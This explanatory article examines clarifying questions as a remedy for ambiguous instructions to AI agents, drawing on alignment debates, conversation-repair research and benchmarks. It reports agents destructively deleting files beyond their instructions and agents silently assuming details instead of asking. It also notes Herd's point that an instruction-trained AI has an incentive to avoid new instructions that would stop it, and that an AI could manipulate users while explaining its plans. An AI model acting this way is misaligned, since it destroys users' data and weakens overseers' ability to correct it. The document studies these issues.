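# Clarifying questions as a remedy for ambiguous instructions to AI, and their limits

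## Ambiguous instructions and the proposal that an AI should ask

An instruction is ambiguous if it can plausibly be understood in more than one way, each leading to a definite course of action. People often give AI systems such instructions. Suppose someone tells an AI agent, a program that can act on a computer by itself, "Clear out the old project files." This could mean archiving the files or deleting them. One proposed remedy is for the agent to ask a clarifying question to find out which meaning the person intended. The idea is old in AI safety research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both included versions of it in the documents that set out how their models should behave.

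The agent can also guess, refuse, or do something reversible, such as moving the files to an archive and telling the person where they are. Refusing keeps the files safe but leaves the job undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, allows most of these options, in any combination. The model may ask immediately or after sketching some plans. It may also state its assumptions, make an informed guess, or take a cautious action that limits the damage from a misunderstanding.

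A piece of hacker folklore illustrates the trouble with guessing. According to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, Warren Teitelman once added a "Do What I Mean" feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. A colleague typed a command to delete the editor's backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. The program displayed a message saying that it had found no such files and was assuming the user meant every file. It then started to delete everything on the disk without waiting for a reply.

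Today's agents carry the same risk. OpenAI gives an example of a misunderstanding in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. In the system card (safety documentation) for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that an instruction as simple as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data.

An AI can often handle an ambiguous instruction by acting reversibly. In one *Model Spec* example, a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, and the approved reply proposes archiving them instead so that the user can get them back. But archiving is itself an interpretation of an instruction like "clear out". It is the wrong one if the disk is full or a contract obliges the person to destroy a client's data, and the person may not discover the mistake for months.

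### Kinds of ambiguity

The intent behind an instruction is what the person giving it wanted done. It can be unclear because a word has several meanings. OpenAI's example is a user who asks for the roster of the Giants, which might be a baseball team in San Francisco, a football team in New York or a baseball team in Japan. "Clear out" is ambiguous in the same way. Intent can also be unclear because details are missing. A user might ask for a Valentine's card to their husband without specifying whether it should be funny or romantic, or giving any information about him. The file instruction also lacks details, since it doesn't specify which project the person means or what counts as old.

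Sometimes the person has not decided what they want. Someone who asks for old files to be cleared out may only be tired of looking at a crowded folder, and may never have considered whether anybody will need the files again. A question can still help, but it prompts the person to decide on the spot, and their answer depends partly on how the agent presents the choice.

The kind of ambiguity does not settle whether the model should ask. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota, which looks like the same kind of ambiguity as in the Giants example. Yet OpenAI wants the model to answer for New York and mention the assumption, and it marks replying with only a clarifying question as a mistake. The *Model Spec* gives no reason for treating the two cases differently. Presumably New York is much the likelier guess, and the user can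 correct a wrong one with one more line of typing. In the Giants example, too, the model may guess if it remembers that the user supports the San Francisco team. And when a developer asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with only code in the reply, the model should choose an environment for the code to run in and note the choice in a comment. The output may be going straight into another program, with nobody there to answer a question.

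In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic's counterpart to the *Model Spec*, Askell and Carlsmith ask the company's model Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who wants "a word that means happy" would probably like several to choose from, so giving only one is too literal. Changing an essay's content is too liberal if the user only asked for it to flow better. They also describe wishes that a question may never bring out, because the user might not mention them even when describing their goals, such as a programmer's wish to keep the code in its current language. The owner of the project files has many such wishes (leave the colleagues' folders alone, don't break the backups), and the agent has to infer them from its general knowledge of people.

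### Intent alignment and the case for asking

Much of the interest in clarifying questions comes from one definition of what makes an AI safe. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that by alignment he specifically meant *intent alignment*, which a system has "if it's trying to do what we want it to do". The system doesn't have to succeed. An agent that archives the project files because it wrongly believes their owner wants to keep them is mistaken but still intent aligned.

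Defenders of intent alignment expect clarifying questions to close much of the gap between trying to do what a user wants and succeeding. An AI that is trying to do what its user wants has a reason to find out what that is, and it can ask. It can therefore be unsure about a great deal, including most of ethics, and still behave well, as long as it recognises when its uncertainty matters. If the AI can check with the user, nobody has to give it a complete account of human values in advance. Assistance games, which model a person and a machine sharing a goal that only the person knows at the start, express a similar idea mathematically.

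The proposal that an AI should ask about ambiguous instructions predates today's language models. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an article from a website on alignment theory, compares two designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, so its designers must get those goals right. A task-directed AI carries out limited orders, and it can "query the user before and during Task performance". Its designers also have less to describe. Adequately describing "cure cancer", in a way that rules out killing the patients, is hard, but it may be easier than adequately describing everything that people value. In the article's words, this changes the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Querying also helps only if the AI successfully identifies the ambiguous situation as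 ambiguous.

In the discussion under that article, Christiano doubted that asking itself adds much safety. He imagined taking a task-directed AI that behaves safely when it consults its user and altering it so that it usually predicts the user's answer and asks only occasionally. Unless it predicted badly, he argued, the altered AI should avoid catastrophe about as well as the original, and it would spare people the burden of consultation, which he expected to become impractical quickly. He granted that it would make mistakes about what people want but thought most would be harmless, because predicting that users will not order their own deaths does not require a subtle understanding of human values.

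Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment theorist, replied that an AI that fully and correctly predicts what people want is probably much harder to build than a cautious one that keeps its effects small and reports the large ones for checking. The disagreement depends mainly on how good the AI's model of its user is, since an AI with a very good model would hardly need to ask questions. An AI with gaps in its model badly needs to ask, but if it doesn't know where the gaps are, it will fail to ask about them. Neither side of the exchange fully resolves this problem.

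### "Do what I mean and check"

Seth Herd (2023), in *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI*, proposed "do what I mean" as the main goal for AGI. With this goal, the system's makers would not need to decide what is good for humanity for all time, and its users could change their minds as often as they liked. Herd also expected the method to improve as AI does, because a smarter AI is better at working out what a person probably means and at realising when it isn't sure. Replying to a comment, he said the AI should check with the user either when its estimate of the consequences passes a threshold the user has set or when it has conflicting models of what the user might mean. The file agent would probably have to ask for both reasons, since deletion is hard to undo and "clear out" has two readings.

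The fuller version is called "do what I mean and check". Herd (2024), in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, describes an agent that learns what people tend to mean by what they say but doesn't try to work out what they want deep down. He compares it to a good employee who, when the boss asks for some reports for the first time, repeats back which reports they will be, where the information will come from and when the job will be finished. The employee doesn't arrange a vacation for the boss without asking, even when they feel certain the boss wants one.

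In a similar example from OpenAI, a user tells the assistant to book a business trip to London, and the assistant first states its plan, including a $4,000 spending limit that the user never mentioned. The user can then correct a guess that would otherwise have stayed hidden. This kind of check doesn't require the agent to notice an ambiguity, which is an advantage over asking only when it detects one.

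Herd's own estimate shows how much the scheme depends on checking. He estimated, without citing a measurement, that the language models of 2024 understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time. Even at that rate, an agent could misunderstand nearly one instruction in ten, which is a high error rate for an agent that can delete things. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) judged the approach harder to get right than he had thought, but more likely to be tried. An AI rewarded in training for completing its last instruction has a reason to avoid any new one that would stop it, and a clarifying question gives the user a chance to issue one. His best fix was to rank the next instruction above the current one. He still thought it useful for an AI to predict the likely outcome of a major request before carrying it out. He warned, however, that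 this would help only in proportion to how well the AI predicts, and would not prevent every mistake.

The companies want less checking than Herd does. Askell and Carlsmith reserve questions for "cases of genuine ambiguity", and they list asking more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault of over-cautious models. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects. The case for frequent checking depends on each check being only a small burden on the person, and the companies evidently don't think it is.

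### Ontology

An ontology is the set of objects, categories and distinctions a mind uses to describe the world. People's ontologies overlap so much that they seldom have to think about them, but a machine's may differ. Alignment theorists first studied this problem in connection with goals. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* gives a deliberately unrealistic example in which programmers who know atomic physics but no nuclear physics try to tell an AI what a diamond is. The AI's model of the world treats carbon atoms as basic elements, so the programmers can define diamond in terms of them. If the AI then learns about protons and neutrons and rebuilds its model, carbon atoms are no longer basic elements in it, and the definition no longer refers to anything, although the diamonds in the world have not changed.

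Asking may not avoid this problem. Nobody has to write the goal down in the machine's terms beforehand, but the agent still has to phrase its question in some terms, and the person may understand them differently. Suppose the person uses "old project files" to mean files from finished projects, while the agent sorts files by the date of their last change. The agent asks whether it may delete the old files, the ones that nobody has changed in two years. The person, thinking of finished projects, agrees. Although the agent asked and the person answered honestly, the agent deletes a signed contract for a project still under way, which nobody had changed because it was meant to stay as signed.

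Human categories still have to be matched to machine categories, but in the question rather than in the instruction. This is easier, since the person can ask to see a list of the files and will probably spot the contract. However, a machine may also draw distinctions that can't be shown as a list or named with a word that a person would recognise.

### The steps of asking

To ask successfully, the agent has to notice that the instruction has more than one reading, decide whether a question is worth the interruption, and phrase it so that the person understands. It then has to interpret the answer, which may be vague or may address a different question, and act on it.

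Discussions of clarifying questions easily overlook mistakes in carrying out an instruction. In a February 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, had deleted a folder with roughly 15 years of family photos while organizing his wife's desktop. The agent had been asked to delete temporary Office files, a description that clearly doesn't cover family photos. Davidov later reported that Apple's support staff had helped to recover the photos. If his account is right, the agent made its mistake in carrying out the instruction, so asking what the instruction meant would not have prevented the deletion, but checking the list of files beforehand might have.

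Arbital's material on AIs that query their users gave an early list of much that can go wrong before the AI acts. The AI may miss a harmful plan, or flag so many harmless ones that the user never reaches the harmful one. The user may not understand what the AI flags, or may understand it but misjudge it. The AI may also come to favour harmful plans that the user will not recognise as harmful, or end up manipulating the user while explaining itself.

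## How people clear up misunderstandings in conversation

People run into unclear speech all the time and usually sort it out within seconds. Linguists call the methods for doing this *repair*. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the classic description, based on tapes of everyday talk. The paper uses "repair" rather than "correction" because often nobody has made a mistake. For example, a speaker searching for a name is doing repair, and so is a listener who asks about a word they missed.

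### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

One person can start a repair and another can finish it. Speakers often start and finish their own repairs, as in "this year, I mean this quarter". A speaker can also start a repair that the listener finishes. One speaker could remember only the surname Watts, and the listener supplied "Dan Watts". Listeners sometimes do both, as when one person said a therapy group had been "playing around" in the gym and the other offered "fooling around" instead. A listener can also start a repair that the speaker finishes. When Dan said that Al was there that day, Roger asked "He is?", and Dan changed his answer to "Well, he was."

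A clarifying question works like Roger's. The agent points to the trouble, and the person who gave the instruction fixes it.

In the taped conversations that Schegloff and colleagues studied, speakers corrected themselves far more often than others corrected them. One reason is that speakers get the first chance, because listeners usually wait until the end of the turn and often a moment longer. In a children's game, Steven counted "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan let him reach ten before she asked "Eleven?" Even when listeners know the correction, they tend to let the speaker make it. Ken said he liked the waiter over there, Al asked "Wait-er?", and Ken said "Waitress, sorry." Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction, meaning a regularity in how conversation is organised, not a wish of the people talking. An AI agent has a stronger reason than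 Al to let the other person make the correction, because Al could see the waitress, but the agent can't see what the owner of the project files had in mind.

Sometimes a speaker learns of a misunderstanding only from the reply. In one exchange, Annie asked which ones were closed and which were open, and the other person said "most of them" and started pointing. "I don't mean on the shelters," she said, "I mean on the roads." *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a study of repair in language models, calls this *third-position repair* because the correction comes in the third turn. An AI that guesses instead of asking relies on the user to make this correction. That is fine for a draft letter, which the user can read and send back, but if the AI deletes the wrong file, the correction may come too late to recover it.

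### From "Huh?" to "You mean ...?"

A listener who starts a repair can identify the problem more or less precisely. "Huh?" and "What?" are the least precise. In one recording, a speaker asked whether a man had ever got married or anything, the listener said "Huh?", and the speaker had to repeat the whole question. A word like "Who?" narrows the problem to one part of the sentence. Someone who heard that Sibbie's sister had had a baby boy asked "Who?" and needed to hear only "Sibbie's sister". The listener can also combine a question word with some of the speaker's own words. When Sue complained about semis driving past at night, Bob asked "All the what?" and she said "Semis." Sometimes the listener only has to repeat a phrase. A student who claimed to be home by "one ten" was asked "One ten?" and changed the time to two o'clock, because class ended at one ten.

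The most exact form of clarifying question is a guess at what the speaker meant, often starting with "you mean". When one speaker mentioned planning to stay until Monday, the listener started to repeat the phrase, broke off, and said "oh, you mean like a week from tomorrow". The speaker only had to agree. Schegloff and colleagues took the way listeners interrupt themselves like this as evidence that they prefer stronger forms, which locate the trouble more precisely. Listeners also move to stronger forms when weaker ones fail. When one speaker mentioned a cousin who taught "there", the listener asked "Where?", then "Columbia?", then "You mean Manhattan?" The speaker immediately said that the last guess was wrong.

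The file agent has the same choices. "What do you mean?" makes the owner explain everything again, and "Which projects?" asks for one missing detail. "Do you mean the projects that finished last year?" takes one word to answer if the guess is right.

In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues tested whether the same order holds outside English. They filmed families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from eight language families, including Lao, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, they counted 2,053 cases of a listener starting a repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. Every language had the same three basic types: an open request such as "Huh?", a request about one part such as "Who?", and an offer to confirm such as "She had a boy?" These three types made up 92 percent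 of cases on average.

The researchers concluded that people make the most specific request for clarification they can. They estimated a 78 percent chance that a listener would use an open request when noise had interfered with the original remark, and a 39 percent chance when nothing obvious had interfered. If an open request failed to clear things up, the chance that the next one would also be open fell to about 17 percent. Given the 39 percent figure, the rule seems fairly loose, although a recording can't show how much a listener took in.

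Specific questions were longer than open requests. The average open request was about 4 written characters long, and the average offer 13. But specific questions got shorter answers, and a question and its answer together were on average about as long as the remark they repaired.

### Grounding and joint effort

Psychologists explain the listener's extra work with the idea of *grounding*, the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that it takes both a speaker saying something and a listener accepting it as understood. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". It took two turns after Alan's question before Barbara could accept it as understood.

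People need to understand each other only well enough for the purpose at hand. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026) contrasts air traffic control, which may demand perfect accuracy, with small talk in a checkout line, where politeness is enough. Clark and Brennan report that customers calling British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70 percent of the time. By this standard, an AI agent should have much better evidence that it has understood an instruction before deleting files than before writing a Valentine's card.

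Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed that people try to minimise their joint effort, meaning the work both do from the start of an utterance until both accept it. They tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the partners and the same 12 abstract figures in front of each student. One student, the director, had to get the other to put the figures in the right order, and each pair did this six times. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, because the partners had worked out descriptions together and could reuse them. One figure was first described as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and eventually as "the ice skater".

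A listener may offer a guess because it can reduce the joint effort of the conversation. Asking "You mean a week from tomorrow?" takes the listener several words, but it can save the speaker a whole sentence. Asking "Huh?" takes the listener less effort but leaves the speaker to do the work. A guess is worth making only if it has a fair chance of being right, since a wrong one may lead to another round of clarification. Decision theory can state this trade-off exactly.

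Some evidence counts against this account. Davies (2006) coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues and found more support for the idea that each person minimises their own effort. The results from the 12 languages point the other way, because a purely selfish listener would nearly always say "Huh?" But a good guess doesn't prove generosity, since it may also spare the listener from hearing the whole remark again. The motive hardly matters for the design of an AI, because a good guess saves the user work either way.

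The medium affects how often people try to repair misunderstandings. Clark and Brennan point out that a spoken "okay" fits easily into a conversation, while a typed one is harder to time and may interrupt the other person. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Corti and Gillespie in which people started fewer repairs when they communicated through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew that an artificial agent had produced the words. Users may therefore let a chatbot's odd reply pass when they would have questioned the same reply from a person.

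### When people ask, and when language models do

People ask few questions about each other's ambiguous words. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 dialogues from a building game similar to Minecraft, in which an "architect" who can see the target structure tells a "builder" which blocks to place. Experts had marked 40 places where a phrase such as "that" or "the red end" could refer to more than one thing. Only one of these was near something a player later asked about.

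The players did ask questions, but mostly about the task. Builders asked "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented" when the architect had left those details out. Much of the ambiguity in the wording was harmless. If the architect says "that's perfect", it makes little difference what exactly "that" covers. But some of it caused trouble, as when an architect asked for a block on each side of "the previous one" and the builder guessed wrong, rebuilt it and asked "like that?" Builders often acted first and checked afterwards, which is sensible when a misplaced block is easy to move.

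Language models given the same dialogues did the reverse, asking more about what words referred to and less about the task. In response to "the previous one", a model asked which position the architect meant. The largest model tested, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the game, while the human builders asked about none. But the builder's prompt required the models to include a question if the instruction might be unclear, and most of the models were small or old. The experiment is better evidence of which ambiguities a model picks out when pushed to ask than of how often it would ask unprompted.

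Without such a push, the models researchers have tested seldom asked clarifying questions. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took real conversations, each led by a teacher, an emotional supporter or a charity fundraiser, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message at each point. The model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgment. In the emotional support conversations, about 3 percent of the human supporters' messages contained a clarifying question, and none of the model's did.

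In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) examined logs of people using chatbots. The models clarified something in 2 percent of their turns and the users in 6 percent. Users also asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the models did. The clarification figures compare people and models in different roles, so the threefold gap is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. In another dataset, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2 percent of turns.

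The bigger difference was in how often users had to fix things afterwards. They corrected the chatbot or reworded their request in about 23 percent of turns, compared with 7 percent when the assistant was human. The tasks differed too, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the human assistants asked at better moments or guessed better. The chatbots also gave more than the user had asked for in 45 percent of their turns, which is one way to cover several readings of a request without asking which was meant. In one set of logs, 12 percent of users' opening messages were attempts to fix a misunderstanding, but after one such attempt, there was a 30 percent chance that the user's next message would be another. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard from start to finish.

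Shaikh and colleagues used these logs to build Rifts, a test of 1,740 real requests, some of which call for a question ("I need to remove a heart") and some of which don't. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23 percent accuracy, below the 33 percent expected from chance. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was called for, and about 2 percent of the time when one was. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The answer key is also indirect, because it relies on predictions of where users would run into trouble, not on evidence that a question would have helped them. Even so, a small Llama model rose to 54 percent when a separate program predicted such trouble and prompted it to ask, which suggests that it could write a question but needed help detecting when one was called for.

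### What repair depends on

A listener can start a repair only after noticing that something is wrong. The person who asked about Monday had realised that "Monday" could mean more than one day. Someone who had thought of only one day would have carried on, and Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that carrying on signals understanding even when the listener is mistaken. AI models can have the same trouble. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), Qwen-72B was overconfident, and its requests for clarification did not track its uncertainty well.

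A guess at what someone meant also has to be put in words that both people understand. When a speaker complained that single beds were "thin", a listener could ask "You mean narrow?" because both knew the difference between the two words. A machine can't offer such a guess about a distinction that people have no word for.

If the listener guesses wrong, the next turn has to reveal it. Clark and Brennan borrow an example from the Marx Brothers, in which Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get a hold of him and he replies that he is very ticklish. She can tell immediately that he has misunderstood. Chatbots' replies often reveal much less. Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots acknowledge too readily, which gives users a false sense that they have been understood. *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that clarifying questions may add to this, because people who have answered one may feel better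 understood and check the result less carefully. Suppose the file agent reports, "Done, I've cleared out the old project files." The owner couldn't tell whether it had archived the files or deleted them. "Done, I've deleted 340 files" would reveal the mistake, but only after the agent had made it.

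## Noticing that an instruction has more than one reading

An agent can ask only about readings it has considered. If the file agent assumes "clear out" means "delete", it won't think to ask whether the owner wants the files archived. But an agent that doesn't ask may also have considered archiving, judged deletion the more likely meaning, and gone ahead. The owner can't tell which happened, although the first agent needs a better way of thinking of alternatives and the second needs a different rule for when to ask. An agent can also ask about something that makes no difference, such as whether to start with the largest folder, and still delete the wrong files.

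### The tank classifier

Alignment theorists took up this problem before language models could follow instructions, so they described it in terms of systems that learn from labelled examples. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates it with an old story about a neural network that researchers trained to find tanks in a forest. The network did well on their photographs, but they had photographed the tanks on sunny days and the empty forest on cloudy days, and the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

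Induction here means generalising from examples. Another version of the article, Arbital's *Inductive ambiguity*, defines an inductive ambiguity as a case where more than one simple concept fits the examples and the system needs to find out which one the user meant. "Tanks", "sunny days" and "bright pictures" all fit the photographs. "Bright pictures" is by far the simplest for a machine, so a system that prefers simple explanations will settle on it.

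The story is probably a legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992, which differ on the weather, the time of day and whose tanks they were. It suggests that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled hearing a talk about a network that could detect tanks and pointing out that one picture was sunny and the other cloudy. The researchers had apparently chosen their training pictures well enough to avoid the problem. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, recounts a less famous but better-sourced case, which they heard from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich. A classifier in his laboratory had learned to identify bugs on microscope slides by the size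 of the air bubbles. Different bugs had been put on slides on different days, and the bubble size had also changed from day to day.

A system that has learned the wrong concept can ask many questions without discovering its mistake. A common way to learn a concept from few examples is to ask the user about borderline cases. In Arbital's example, a system meant to recognize tanks has instead learned to recognize bright pictures, so it might show the user patches of random pixels at medium brightness. The baffled user correctly labels them all "not tanks", and the system concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks, which makes its wrong concept more precise.

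The file agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the owner has labelled twenty folders "old", all from finished projects and untouched for two years. If the agent has learned a rule about dates, it may ask about a folder untouched for 23 months, then one untouched for 20. The owner answers according to whether each project has finished, and the agent adjusts its cutoff. It would learn much more by asking about a finished project whose folder somebody changed last week. But to think of that question, it would already need to recognize that "old" could refer to either the date of the last change or whether the project has finished.

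Arbital suggests ways a system might discover that it has missed a concept. It could generate new examples of the concept it has learned and check whether a second program can tell them from the real ones. Random bright pictures would contain no tanks, so the second program would easily tell them apart. Or the system could block the concept it has learned, train again, and see whether another concept also separates the examples. Arbital reports no tests of these ideas. Neither method would reveal which missing concept the user cared about, since random bright pictures would lack trees and shadows as well as tanks.

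### Wind, elevation and brains

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagined a system that learns what people value from labelled outcomes, in which happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly. The programmers might never think to include examples of machines that look human and only imitate happiness. The system could then rate such machines as highly as people and fill the world with them. Soares therefore wanted the system to identify features that the examples barely cover and ask its operators about them.

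However, examples leave many features open, and a system can notice these gaps without knowing which ones matter. Soares imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. All of these questions concern real gaps, since the examples don't show whether a happy person on a windy mountain counts for less. But the system doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

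People find it obvious that an ambiguity about brains matters more than one about breezes, but the examples alone don't make this obvious to a machine. Soares listed the problem as open and proposed studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, or looking for a compact rule that would pick out the important ambiguities.

### Disagreement between hypotheses

Taylor and colleagues reviewed the machine learning methods available in 2016 for spotting ambiguity. A Bayesian classifier, for example, tracks the probability of different rules. If one of its variables represents how much light levels matter, it will be unsure about a tank on a cloudy day and can ask. But it needs to have that variable, which Taylor and colleagues considered quite difficult to arrange in practice. An active learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the examples so far and asks the user about a case on which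 they disagree. This avoids the problem of borderline questions, as long as "tanks" is one of the hypotheses.

A stricter method, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"), classifies a new case only if all its remaining hypotheses agree about it, and otherwise asks. Suppose it starts with *N* hypotheses, each of which classifies every case, and one of them is correct. Whenever it asks, at least two hypotheses disagree, so the reply eliminates at least one. It therefore asks at most *N* − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. If the file agent had three hypotheses about what "old" meant, it would need at most two questions.

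The guarantee does not hold if none of the hypotheses is correct. Suppose the agent has only two hypotheses, that "old" means untouched for two years or that it means created more than three years ago. The signed contract for a project still under way could satisfy both. The agent would then delete the contract without asking, because it cannot tell from the agreement between its hypotheses that both are wrong.

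In 2016, researchers knew efficient versions of KWIK only for simple sets of hypotheses. A variant that tolerates some wrong sets of hypotheses may need exponentially more answers as the problem becomes more complex. Another method, conformal prediction, gives a list of plausible labels that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time if new cases resemble old ones. Taylor and colleagues thought this guarantee too weak for systems where even one error could do serious harm.

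### Could a capable system work it out?

Christiano, commenting on the Arbital article, doubted that noticing the ambiguity was the hard part. He thought a moderately sophisticated reasoner could recognize it, since it could predict what a person would say about a new picture that two concepts classify differently. The problem, he wrote, seemed to be "about motivation rather than inductive capability". Soares had similarly argued that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information to deduce that they care more about brains than breezes, but that it would be hard to design the system to use that information in the right way.

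Another commenter replied that this takes too much for granted, because a system that is still using induction to learn what a "user" is and what the user wants can't rely on already knowing those things whenever it faces an ambiguity. A further comment agreed, adding that easy early inferences can guide harder later ones, but designers would have to think carefully about how much to trust the earliest.

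The reply has less force against language models than against the systems its author had in mind. Models learn a lot about people from text before anyone trains them to follow instructions. If asked what "clear out the old project files" might mean, a current model will surely mention archiving. But the same model might not consider archiving when it gets the instruction in the middle of a job, or might consider it and not say so.

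### Missed readings and silent agents

One way to tell whether an agent missed an ambiguity or noticed it but didn't ask is to vary how strongly the instructions encourage questions. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues did this with 500 real software issues in *Ambig-SWE* (2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They had GPT-4o write a vague summary of each issue that left out much of the detail. They gave coding agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether the agents asked anything in their first three turns. In a neutral prompt, they told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. In a moderate one, they told it to check that it had all the necessary information, and in a strong one, that asking was critical to success.

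The six models date from 2024 and 2025. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of vague issues on which the model failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of complete issues on which it asked needlessly.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
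| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

With the strong prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 missed far fewer vague issues and also asked fewer needless questions. It could evidently tell vague issues from complete ones, so in some earlier cases it had probably noticed the vagueness and chosen not to ask. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a prompt that stresses questions may also make a model look harder for gaps. Llama, by contrast, asked questions about 91 percent of the vague issues and 95 percent of the complete ones under the moderate prompt, so it had started asking more without getting better at noticing which issues were vague.

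Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any of the three prompts. But when Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions in a separate experiment, Qwen asked about six per issue and obtained more information than any other model. How often it asked by choice was therefore a poor measure of how well it could identify missing information. Requiring questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its success rate on complete issues, and Llama reached 54 percent.

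The summaries should have been easy to recognise, since they were much shorter and vaguer than the full issues. Real issues that lack information tend to include more code and error messages, which could make the gaps harder to see.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined what agents ask about when explicitly told to ask. GPT-4o rewrote each of 750 programming problems to be ambiguous in three different ways, giving 2,250 tasks. One version hid the goal, so a request to add up the even numbers in a list became a request to "process" the list. Another left out a condition, such as the requirement that a palindrome be the shortest possible. The third replaced an exact term with a vague one, such as "sort" with "organize". Three senior engineers checked the rewritten problems.

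Li and colleagues tested eleven coding agents, most of them built on models from 2025, and told them to ask when an instruction was unclear rather than guess. In their first replies, the agents' questions covered 77 to 87 percent of the main points that needed clearing up, but only 54 to 66 percent of the missing technical details. By the end of a longer conversation, GPT5-Coder had recovered 95 percent of the missing details and CodeLlama 39 percent. All eleven agents scored lower on the main points in the longer conversations than in a single reply. That is strange if the two scores measure the same skill, so small differences between agents probably mean little.

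Agents can fail in different ways on an ambiguous word such as "organize". In one example, the user wanted a list organised by its "id". GPT-5 Coder asked whether this meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. CodeLlama wrote code that sorted the list in ascending order, with no sign that it had considered another reading. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about the structure of the items and took three turns to reach the sorting order. Li and colleagues also found agents that invented their own conditions, with statements like "I will assume the data is sorted", which show that the agent noticed the gap and decided not to ask.

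GPT-4o solved 89 percent of these tasks when it had the missing information and 9 percent when it had to guess. Much of that gap comes from how the tasks were designed, because nobody could guess that "process the list" meant adding up the even numbers. Li and colleagues concluded that vague terms were the hardest kind of ambiguity, and GPT-4o did worst on them, at 7 percent. But most agents recovered missing details about equally well for all three kinds. Every task was ambiguous, so an agent that always asked would not have scored lower for asking too often.

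### Asking about what matters

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests whether agents ask about the right things. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records, and an "operator", played by a person or a program, knows some facts that the records lack. The missing facts are more about the state of the world than the meaning of words, but their effect is similar to that of ambiguous wording, since several plans fit the request and the agent can't tell which is right.

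In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1's recorded return deadline is 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin. An agent can learn both facts by asking about everything, but if it has thought about its plan, it will ask about vehicle 1.

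The benchmark uses an optimisation program to calculate how much each fact matters. A plan's loss runs from 0 for the best plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. If L₀(*x*) is the loss of plan *x* when the fact is false and L₁(*x*) is its loss when the fact is true, then the cost of not knowing the fact is

Δ = min over all plans *x* of max(L₀(*x*), L₁(*x*)).

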